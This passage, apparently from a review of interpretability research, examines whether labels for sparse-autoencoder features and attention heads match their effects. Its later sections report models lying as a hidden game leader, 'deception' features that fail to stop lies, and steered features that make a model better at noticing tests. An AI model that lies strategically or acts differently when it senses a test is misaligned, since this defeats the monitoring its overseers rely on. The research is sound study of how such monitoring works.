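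The last two rows of the table weaken this result considerably. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and at least 60% of its words are distinct. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, compared with 89 without steering. Most of the others repeated phrases about pondering. At +1000, none were intact. A model that can only repeat a few phrases will not produce a disclaimer, so the absence of disclaimers at +1000 shows little about the feature.

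The standard check missed nearly all of this damage because it detects only very short answers and words or characters repeated back to back. Another common check measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model. It scored the broken texts better than those with a real change of voice, because recycled phrases are easy to predict.

The researchers found a cleaner example in Gemma-2 2B, in a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison". When they steered it at a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97% of answers to 61%, and the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The words were as varied as in unsteered text, and 89% of the answers were intact. This result contradicts the label less than the Qwen result does, because suppressing the feature reduced disclaimers, as expected. Many answers contained both a disclaimer and the "we" voice.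 The label was incomplete, because nothing in it suggests a change of pronoun.

"AI self-disclaimer" may also have been a poor label for the Qwen feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave four of its most strongly activating texts to two fresh runs of a language model and asked for a label. Both labels referred to introspective reflection and neither to disclaimers, although two of the texts opened with a disclaimer. "Introspective reflection" would have predicted the contemplative voice fairly well, so the mismatch may have come more from a poor reading of the inputs than from a gap between inputs and effects. The texts also came only from the paper's own prompts, and a broader collection might have suggested a better label still.

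The paper does not estimate how often a label fails at other steering strengths. A rule fixed in advance flagged one of 50 Qwen features, and the texts steered with that feature were single words separated by commas. The same rule failed to flag the disclaimer feature. At the strengths that changed Qwen's style, its text was usually already becoming incoherent, so there were few style changes in coherent text to find.

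### Suppressing three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next combined the disclaimer feature with two others from Qwen, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". They used three introspective prompts and three practical ones: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing any one of the features at −500 left the practical answers readable. When the researchers suppressed all three, some answers kept their layout but lost their content. One soup recipe had the usual headings but was filled with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+".

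The three features together also push the model harder than one does. Each direction has a length of 1, and their overlaps (cosine similarities) are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

√(3 + 2 × (−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) ≈ 1.91

At a strength of −500, the joint push therefore has a length of about 955, and the fair comparison is with a single direction at −1000. The researchers counted answers with code-like placeholders under four conditions:

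| What they steered | Strength | Answers with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| The three labelled features together | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Five other sets of three features | −500 | 0 of 360 |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

The size of the push cannot explain the placeholders, since random directions of almost the same length rarely produced any. The counting program found six cases with random directions, and at least three of those were ordinary phrases such as "fiscal year (FY)". The result also depends on which three features are suppressed. The five other sets contained features that were active on the practical prompts, and suppressing some of these sets broke far more answers in other ways, but none produced a placeholder.

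The features labeled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos" matter for a soup recipe, but their labels don't suggest this. Steering them one at a time at −500 wouldn't have revealed it either.

The evidence is thin in places, though. It rests on seven answers, four of them recipes, and the difference between the three features and the philosophy feature alone could be due to chance. The vocabulary in these texts was 44% less varied than normal with the three features and 35% less varied with either the philosophy feature or random directions, so the experiment compares damaged models with each other rather than with a healthy one. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature with a similar total push did about as much harm as suppressing three. Random directions did much less harm in all three models.

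### Whether the model needs a feature

People can easily disagree about what a feature labeled "philosophy-of-mind" should do. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose simpler features, each tied to a single word and its variants. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that word. For comparison, they also removed other features of similar strength.

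They repeated this in all 208 layers of seven pairings of a language model with a set of SAEs. In 178 of those layers, removing the single-word features lowered the scores of their own words significantly more than removing the comparison features did. So these labels are usually at least partly right about what the features cause.

Many of the effects were small. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiation, so if a word's score falls by x and the others stay the same, its odds are multiplied by e⁻ˣ. For features tied to numbers, the average fall was 0.522, which cuts the odds by about 41%. For ordinary nouns, which made up just over half of the features, the average fall was 0.063, which cuts the odds by about 6%. Only 13% of the noun features changed the score by more than 0.1.

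The choice of measurement may partly explain this. A feature for "dog" is active when the model has just read "dog", but the researchers measured the score for "dog" as the next word, and a word seldom follows itself. Removing a feature for "New" might harm the prediction of "York" more than the prediction of another "New", and this test would not detect that.

The effect also depended on depth. In Gemma-2 2B, removing features from late layers lowered the word's final score at least 13 times as much as removing them from early layers. But removing early features caused more disruption in the layers that followed. An analyst who looked only at the final score could wrongly conclude that an early feature does almost nothing.

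Other parts of the activity often made up for a missing feature. Cho and colleagues ranked all tokens by how strongly the activity in the feature's layer pointed to them, before and after removing the feature. The word's rank stayed within twice its old value for 96% to 98% of features in LlamaScope, a published collection of SAEs for Llama models, and for 62% to 71% in a similar collection for Gemma-2 models.

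Some of that difference may arise because the two collections describe different language models. But even with two sets of SAEs for the same Gemma models, removing matching features caused different amounts of damage. A label moved to another SAE therefore needs to be tested again, against both the new feature's inputs and its effects.

The label "necessary" is also too strong for what this test can show. If removing a feature lowers a word's odds by 6% and barely changes the word's rank, the feature contributes to the prediction, but the model can make nearly the same prediction without it.

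### When an intervention misleads

Strong steering puts a model in states that probably never occur on ordinary text. With Qwen's philosophy feature at −1000, the activity vector was 57% longer than normal and pointed about 50 degrees away from its usual direction. To calculate an output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the activation of the strongest feature present. A feature may behave differently under such strong steering than on ordinary text, and its label is supposed to describe its behavior on ordinary text. Weaker steering is more realistic, but its effects are harder to see. Replacing a feature's value with one it takes on a similar prompt, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons, avoids some of this problem.

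A change in the output is not enough to support a label, because strong steering in almost any direction changes the output. Steering with the 50 random directions reduced the variety of Qwen's words by about a third, and the standard check classified 8.5% of the resulting answers as broken. If steering a feature labelled "deception" produces odd answers, a researcher therefore has to show that random directions of the same length, and features with other labels, do not have the same effect.

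Ablation avoids the large push because it sets a feature to zero, and most features are already at zero on any given input. But other components can compensate for the missing feature. Suppose a website calls a corrected version of `is_valid_email` at signup, and a different function checks the address again before saving it. A programmer who deleted the first check would see the site reject the same addresses as before, and might conclude that the function did nothing. Deleting both checks would show that the site needs at least one of them, but not which one normally catches the bad addresses.

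## Trials of labelling methods on systems whose function is known

Nobody can look up what a feature in a trained model does. If a labelling method mislabels a feature and the scoring method gives the label a high score, both errors can go unnoticed. Researchers can catch such errors by testing the methods on systems they already understand, either because they built them or because the systems have learned nothing.

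### Functions built to be described

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*FIND*, 2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions and asked language models to work out what each one does. The models could run a function on inputs they chose but could not see its code. Some functions take numbers, and others alter text, for instance by reversing a word. "Entity" functions behave like a feature with a one-concept label. They return a number near 1 if a word fits a hidden concept, such as road transport, and near 0 otherwise. "Relation" functions look up facts. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America.

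For functions on numbers and text, the model also wrote code that was supposed to do the same thing, and the researchers compared its outputs with the original's. To score a description in words, a second language model read it and picked which of three examples fitted, so guessing would score 33%. GPT-4 did best of the four models tested:

| Function | Scored by | GPT-4 choosing inputs | GPT-4 given ten examples | Both |
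|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Its code | 33% | – | – |
| Text | Its code | 23% | – | – |
| Text | Choice of three | 82% | – | – |
| Entities | Choice of three | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relations | Choice of three | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Overall, the best model working from its own inputs failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. But the gap between the two scores for text functions still matters, because it results from how the descriptions were scored. A vague description is often enough to pick the right example out of three. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a similar three-way choice to test labels of SAE features.

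Some of GPT-4's descriptions contradicted its own test results. For the road transport function, it got 0.98 for "car" and "bus" but only 0.13 for "train", yet it described the function as detecting "ground transportation vehicles", which would include trains. Another function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input rises from about 4 to 8. GPT-4 tested every whole number in that range but placed the fall between −6 and 0. The models also missed exceptions that covered only a small part of a function's inputs.

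GPT-4 often failed on entity functions because it started with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which are uninformative about a function for spiders. Giving it two relevant examples among eight irrelevant ones raised its score from 56% to 89%. Top-activating contexts likewise give an analyst of SAE features relevant examples to start from.

### Networks that carry out a known program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for most language models. One of their programs calculates, at each position in a text, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

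The compiled network stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, `is_x` records whether the current letter is an x, and `frac_prevs` holds the answer. One layer sets `is_x`, and an attention head then averages it over the positions so far.

An experimenter can test a labelling method by hiding these names and comparing the method's labels with them. Suppose the method labels the last number "count of x's so far". A count would go from 1 to 4 on "xxxx", but this number stays at 1, so the label is wrong. The experimenter can also test claims about effects. For example, setting `is_x` to 1 at the "a" in "xacx" should change the answers to 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4.

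Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has a direction to itself, so a method that cannot cope with overlapping features might still do well. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known programs, nearly all of them from Tracr. Their training works as follows:

1. Assign each step of the program to a part of the network.
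2. Run the program and the network on one input, but give one step, and the part assigned to it, the values they take on a different input.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network's output matches the program's.
4. Swap values in the unassigned parts as well, and penalise any change in the output.

An earlier version of this training lacked the fourth step. The assigned parts passed every test, but unassigned parts also affected the output. Correct labels for the assigned parts would have left out some of what the network was doing.

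Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits, the connections a network uses for a task. They checked whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC, which intervenes on connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

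This comparison tests whether a method finds the right parts, but gives little evidence of whether it describes them correctly. Gupta and colleagues consider their networks unsuitable for testing descriptions in words. They also left out SAEs, because a network with a single task has too few features. Their record of which parts matter may also be slightly wrong, because some parts that should have been irrelevant changed the output when they were set to zero instead of being swapped for other values.

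Researchers can test SAEs on activity they construct themselves, without a network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mixed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on this activity and counted a direction as recovered if some feature pointed almost the same way. When all the directions were equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%, while another recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. A feature that matches none of the true directions can still fire in a pattern that is easy to label.

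Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used similar artificial data to check the scores researchers use to compare SAEs. Chanin could not check the score for automatic labels this way, because artificial directions have no meaning for a label to express. On a real SAE, that score varied by only about 0.004 around an average of 0.839 over five runs, which shows that it is repeatable but not that it measures the right thing.

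### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story and lists methods that have produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

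SAEs with automatic labels are on that list because of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared trained Pythia language models of several sizes with copies whose weights were random. As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. They trained SAEs on each version, had a language model label 100 features per SAE, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

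In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Labels for the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did somewhat worse.

A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives the same numbers each time a given token appears, and its layers do not erase that regularity, so an SAE can find a feature for a single token. One such feature fired on "papers", and its label correctly mentioned that word. The label is true of the feature's inputs, but it is not evidence that the network learned anything about papers.

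Other labels were also wrong. The strongest examples for one feature were passages about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, but the automatic label described nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. The label "the token 'Stark'" would have been accurate, and nobody would have taken it as evidence of learning.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained from random networks. For each feature, they calculated how its activation is spread over different tokens:

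H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation on its strongest examples. H is 0 if the feature fires only on "Stark", and 3 if it fires equally on eight tokens. In trained models, H rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract things. H was usually lower in random networks. Only trained models had features with both a high H and a label that scored well.

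### Replies and later controls

Several researchers responded in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to label, which would explain the similar scores, and that the random-network examples in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Another cited a control experiment from 2023, in which Anthropic's researchers examined a one-layer model with random weights. They also found single-token features, but could not make much sense of the rest.

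These replies are a stronger defence of SAEs than of the label scores. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones, but they object to treating a high average score as evidence of this. They are right if easy single-token features can produce such a score.

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues ran a related control on trained language models, keeping parts of the SAE random. Labels scored 0.87 on average for these restricted SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones. However, the closest match came from SAEs whose written directions only had to stay near their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), which lets a direction tilt by up to 37 degrees and leaves considerable room for learning. These SAEs also learned freely when each feature should fire, which is what the label score depends on. When the researchers fixed the reading side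 at random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This control is therefore better evidence that label scores don't depend on the written direction than that any random feature can get a good label.

A test that rejects meaningless features can still accept labels that ablation does not support. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labels each SAE feature with the next token whose frequency rises most above its usual level when the feature fires. It accepts the label if the token is more than four times as common there as elsewhere in the text. This test rejected all 16 meaningless features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features. Ablating features that had passed hurt predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active.

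The label test is therefore informative about effects, but more than half of the accepted labels got no support from ablation. Some of those labels may still be right, since other parts of a model can compensate for a missing feature. The 16 meaningless features were also easy to reject, because even the noisy copies of real features had lost most of their association with a token.

### Damaging correct labels on purpose

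Another way to test a scoring measure is to make a correct label worse, as Oikarinen and colleagues did by removing or adding positive labels. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. These are some of the averages for real neurons:

| Measure | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
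| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% |

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 10 passages about dogs in a collection of 10,000. Wrongly labelling 10 other passages as being about dogs makes the concept twice as broad and lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. The AUC drops only from 1 to 0.9995, because the labels are still correct for all 10 passages where the feature fires and for 9,980 of the 9,990 where it doesn't.

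The choice of inputs can make even a good measure unreliable. When Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels for neurons, they calculated correlation on a mixture of the inputs that activated each neuron most strongly and random ones. In the dog example, 25 random passages would include one of the ten false labels only about 2.5% of the time, so the score would rarely change. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in labels that had scored well.

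One test of measures for scoring neuron labels used neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where training assigns each neuron a category. A good measure should give a neuron's correct label a higher score than the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores near 0, correlation over all inputs scored 0.88, F1 scored 0.81, and correlation over only the most strongly activating inputs and random ones scored 0.66.

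### From small systems to large models

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the true circuit in their small networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. A method that fails on an easy case usually fails on harder ones too, but some of the methods they compared may be exceptions because they rely on gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to tiny changes. Gradients in these networks were unusually small, perhaps because of the special training, so these methods might do better on ordinary models.

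Success on artificial data carries over less well to real activity. Korznikov and colleagues changed only how common the artificial directions were, and TopK SAEs went from recovering nearly all of them to fewer than half. Real activity differs from artificial data in many other ways, including correlations between features.

Built functions also have descriptions, because somebody had to describe each one to build it. A feature in a large model may have no accurate short label. FIND cannot test whether a labelling method would detect this or produce a plausible but inaccurate label, as the method that Heap and colleagues tested did for "Stark".

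Researchers can run the random-weight control on a large model without building anything, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing it "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations of a trained model may all do better than explanations of a random one. The paper suggests more demanding comparisons, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a copy of the model from partway through training. If a feature labelled "contract law" appears with the same score in a copy that cannot yet write a grammatical sentence, the feature probably responds to some words that are common in contracts.

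## Case histories: renamed attention heads and "deception" features

Researchers have studied a few parts of real language models closely enough to replace or dispute their labels. One is head 10.7, an attention head in OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, GPT-2 small. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The name 10.7 gives the head's layer and its number within that layer.

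### From "negative name mover" to copy suppression

Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "After John and Mary reached the shop, Mary handed some milk to". The right answer is "John". Three heads contribute most to this answer by copying "John" to the output, and Wang's team called them name movers. They called head 10.7 a negative name mover because it lowers the score for "John", though not by enough to change the answer.

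The label is accurate for these sentences, but it makes the head look like a defect, because the head works against the right answer. The label also gives no one a reason to test the head on text without people's names.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on ordinary web text. They describe its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
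2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Repeating an earlier word is often a bad guess, so the head improves the model's predictions overall by suppressing such repetition. In the sentence about John and Mary, the repeated word is correct, so suppressing it looks harmful.

Using a different task, Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) had already found heads that, when a sequence repeats, lower the score of the token that came next the first time. These are known as anti-induction heads. When McDougall and colleagues measured both anti-induction and negative name moving in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked first on each. A reader could not tell from the names "negative name mover" and "anti-induction head" that they can describe the same head.

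To find out how much of the head's behaviour their own description covers, the researchers calculated

share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

Here D is the average distance between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after a change. For "head removed", the researchers replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average. For "copy suppression only", they let the head respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and only by lowering those tokens' scores. D was then 23.1% of its value with the head removed, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect.

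The older label has no comparable figure because it applies to only one type of sentence. It would not cover the "love" example, or the head's effect after "successfully stopped cocaine and", where the model wrongly predicts "cocaine" again and the actual next word is "alcohol".

The broader description also helped explain a puzzling ablation result. When researchers remove the three name movers, later heads make up for part of the loss. Head 10.7 and a similar head in the next layer account for 39% of this compensation, because they have less copying of "John" to suppress and so stop holding its score down.

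The name "copy suppression" has limits too. McDougall and colleagues cannot predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. They also found that removing its direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident, and they considered whether the head exists to prevent overconfidence. But this effect may be incidental, and if it is, "calibration head" would be another misleading name.

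Later work has found similar behaviour in other ways. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found SAE features in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a token from earlier in the text, and traced them mainly to head 10.7. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked in three other models for the head that contributes most to scoring the correct name above the repeated one. In each model, this head attends to the second "Mary" and lowers the score for "Mary". Because suppression helps produce the right answer here, a researcher who had started with these models would have had no reason to call the head "negative".

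### Induction heads and two meanings of "in-context learning"

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr", the head makes "Okafor" more likely. Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning.

"In-context learning" usually refers to learning a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model should answer "small". Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can improve on this measure just by picking up names and phrases that the text repeats.

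Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, separated the two meanings by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact code for the task. To find function-vector heads, they took each head's average output on prompts for one task and inserted it into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. A head scored high if this made the right answer more likely. In seven of the 12 models they tested, no head ranked in the top 2% on both measures.

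Yin and Steinhardt then removed heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads did the most damage. Removing induction heads also seemed to do some damage, but many induction heads score fairly high as function-vector heads. When the researchers left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as much damage as removing random heads. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

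"Induction head" is a good name for what these heads do on repeated text. The error was to assume that a result about predicting late tokens also applied to learning from examples, because both were called "in-context learning".

Some evidence suggests that induction heads do matter for learning from examples. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found that removing the strongest induction heads harmed this learning more than removing random heads did. The size of their models might explain the result, since they had at most a billion weights and function-vector heads matter less in small models. Overlap between the two kinds of head might also explain it, as it did in Yin and Steinhardt's first comparison. Sabry and Belz also added repeated snippets of random tokens to the training text, which made induction heads more active but did not reliably make the models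 better at learning from examples.

A head's label can also go out of date during training, much like the name of a function whose code has changed. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none had changed the other way. The researchers also consider that these heads may still do induction alongside other work, in which case the label "induction head" would be incomplete rather than wrong.

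### "Deception" features during a lie

A wrong name for an attention head in GPT-2 small mostly inconveniences researchers. But if a feature labelled "deception" has little to do with lying, someone who relies on it to monitor a model could miss lies.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such features with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which one player secretly leads the minority team. The model reads an invented transcript of earlier rounds, learns that it is the hidden leader, and must answer when the other players demand to know its team. It might win by lying, since telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 games per model, too few to estimate how often each one lies.

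They then looked at labelled SAE features in one of Google's Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Of the features they expected to respond, only "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably.

These labels may still accurately describe the text the features respond to. A feature that responds to passages about betrayal has no obvious reason to fire when a model writes "I am a Liberal", which doesn't mention deceit. If so, the mistake is to read "deception" as a description of what the model is doing.

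DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B using features that the company Goodfire had extracted and labelled. In this version of the game the teams were Snails and Slugs, and the model was secretly the Slugmaster. The researchers tried more than 100 features related to deception, and none stopped the model from claiming to be a Snail, even at the lowest setting. The model lied whether they turned the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" fully down or fully up. Turning down a feature labelled "bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool itself worked.

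The researchers call these results preliminary and do not report how often the model lied at each setting. Several features may also contribute to the same lie, so turning down one might change nothing.

*Four Bridges* (2026) steered a model towards honesty in a multiplayer game. As the steering strength rose from the weakest setting to the strongest, the share of games in which the model deceived other players fell from 67% to 0%. The game and method differed from those of DeLeeuw and colleagues, but the result makes it less likely that their attempt failed because steering cannot affect strategic lies. They may instead have steered the wrong features because they relied on the labels.

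### Suppressing "deception" and getting "yes"

A month after *The Secret Agenda*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used some of the same kinds of labels to interpret a model's statements about itself. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, they told Llama 3.3 70B to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked it to answer honestly whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment.

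They had picked six features with labels about deception or roleplay, again from Goodfire. In each run, they suppressed or amplified two to four of them together. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 runs with the features suppressed and 16% of 50 runs with them amplified.

Berg and colleagues also published results for each feature alone, with ten runs per setting. Without steering, 30% of the model's answers were yes.

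| Label of the feature | "Yes" when suppressed (−0.6) | "Yes" when amplified (+0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 10% |
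| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 0% |

Suppressing the two features with the most general labels about deception had the smallest effects, although ten runs are too few to draw a strong conclusion from the difference.

If the model's claims of experience were a performance, Berg and colleagues argue, amplifying roleplay should produce more of them. Instead it produced fewer. Taken at face value, they write, this implies that models may be "roleplaying their denials". The argument has three steps:

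1. Suppressing the features makes the model say more often that it is conscious, and amplifying them makes it say so less often.
2. The features control deception and pretence, so suppressing them brings the model's answers closer to what it represents as true.
3. The "yes" answers are therefore closer than the "no" answers to what the model represents as true about itself.

Step 1 is a measurement. Step 2 depends on the labels, and step 3 doesn't follow without step 2. Concluding that the model is conscious would also require showing that what it represents about itself is correct. Berg and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not show this.

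### The authors' own checks

Berg and colleagues tested the labels. Their best evidence for step 2 comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. It was also more truthful with the features suppressed in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

The TruthfulQA result shows that the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But a wrong answer on TruthfulQA need not be a lie, since a model may repeat a myth without representing it as false. The result also compares suppression with amplification, so amplification might have made the answers worse while suppression left the model no more honest than usual.

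Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after a prompt about Roman history, after a prompt about consciousness as a concept, and with no preparation. The model never reported experience in any of these cases. They take this to mean that the effect depends on the self-referential state. The result also rules out a simpler version of their argument, in which the model always represents itself as conscious and suppression merely lets it say so.

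The self-referential prompt is also the only one that forbids "abstract, third-person explanations". A model that follows this instruction can hardly describe itself from the outside, as a program, which may make it more likely to use the language of experience.

Finally, commercial models are trained to avoid both harmful content and claims of consciousness. If suppression weakened the effects of this training generally, the model should also have produced more violent or sexual text, but the scores for such content stayed at or near the minimum. This is good evidence against a general weakening, though denying consciousness could depend on different features from refusing to write violent text.

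The researchers do not report steering unrelated features equally hard. The result from DeLeeuw and colleagues also casts doubt on step 2, because both teams list "tactical deception and misdirection methods" for the same model, and suppressing that feature did not stop a lie about a fact stated in the prompt. The feature might still influence other kinds of deception.

### Other explanations of the 96%

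If we set aside the "deception" labels, the results fit several other explanations. For example, the features might help the model keep up its trained role as an assistant, which includes saying that it is not conscious. Suppressing them would then make the model less likely to say this, but would not reveal any underlying belief.

The amplified answers suggest another possibility, that the features promote words about pretence. In one, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in others it wrote of simulating and fabricating. Such features could produce these sentences whether or not the model represents them as false, and an answer about consciousness that is full of talk about illusions will usually be a denial.

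Kaiser and Enderby (2026) suggest in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* that steering could also change what the model represents as true. In their own study, they used classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents "yes" as the true answer. They trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, including runs in which they had told the model always to say yes or always to say no. This helped the classifiers distinguish what the model represents as true from what it is about to say.

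Eight models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. However, Kaiser and Enderby did not test the models with the self-referential prompt. The label "truth classifier" also needs its own evidence. A classifier trained on uncontroversial questions might track what people generally say about machines, and it would then favor "no" regardless of what the model represents about itself.

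Steering may also make a model say "yes" to almost any question. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested this with absurd questions, and the rate of "yes" answers reached 12% to 16% at one layer. That is far below 96%, so a general tendency to agree probably explains at most part of the result.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, cite the work of Berg and colleagues as an example of researchers' habit of attributing striking behaviours to appealing ideas that are hard to measure. In their own experiment, Baek, Li and colleagues steered a model with features they had chosen for scheming and with features they had chosen for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Both sets of features made the model better at noticing signs of a test, by similar amounts. Someone who had tried only the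 "scheming" features could have taken the result as support for that label.

Even if the features do control deception, we might learn little from step 3. Berg and colleagues point out that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing them as roleplay. Suppressing roleplay features would then leave the imitation in place.

### An experiment that could test the premise

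To test step 2, researchers could keep the self-referential prompt and the same steering, and ask questions whose answers the model demonstrably knows. Here are three invented questions, with the answer each account predicts when the features are suppressed:

| Question | Suppression stops lying | Suppression weakens the trained denial | Suppression favours "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you conscious? | Yes, if the model represents itself as conscious | Yes | Yes |
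| Are you a Snail? (The model is secretly the Slugmaster.) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is seven an even number? | No | No | Yes |

Berg and colleagues asked only the question about consciousness, on which all three accounts can agree. DeLeeuw and colleagues in effect asked the question about Snails, without the self-referential prompt, and the model kept lying. The new experiment should also include steering with random features at the same strength, for comparison.

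If suppression reliably stopped the model from telling known lies without affecting its arithmetic, that would support step 2. Researchers could then run Kaiser and Enderby's classifiers while the model answers the question about consciousness, to see whether suppression changes only the answer or also what the model appears to represent as true. Kaiser and Enderby suggest combining the two approaches.

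### Labels based on effects

Researchers can avoid relying on automatic labels by calling something a deception feature only if changing it changes deceptive behaviour. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. (A transcoder is similar to an SAE but approximates what a layer computes.) They gave the model a secret word, told it the word had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They kept a feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed the secret word.

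This produced 112 features. Suppressing the ten most common together made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have hidden it. Amplifying them made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it would otherwise have revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it would otherwise have hidden it.

The test supports the claim that the features affect what the model does, but "deception" is a doubtful name for that effect. A model that withholds a password because someone told it to is keeping a secret, and need not mislead anybody. The two most influential features had the labels "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", which fit the task better. Lim and colleagues also drew their comparison groups from the other features on their list of 112, so the test shows that the selected features had stronger effects than the rest of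 the list, but not how they compare with features unrelated to secrecy.

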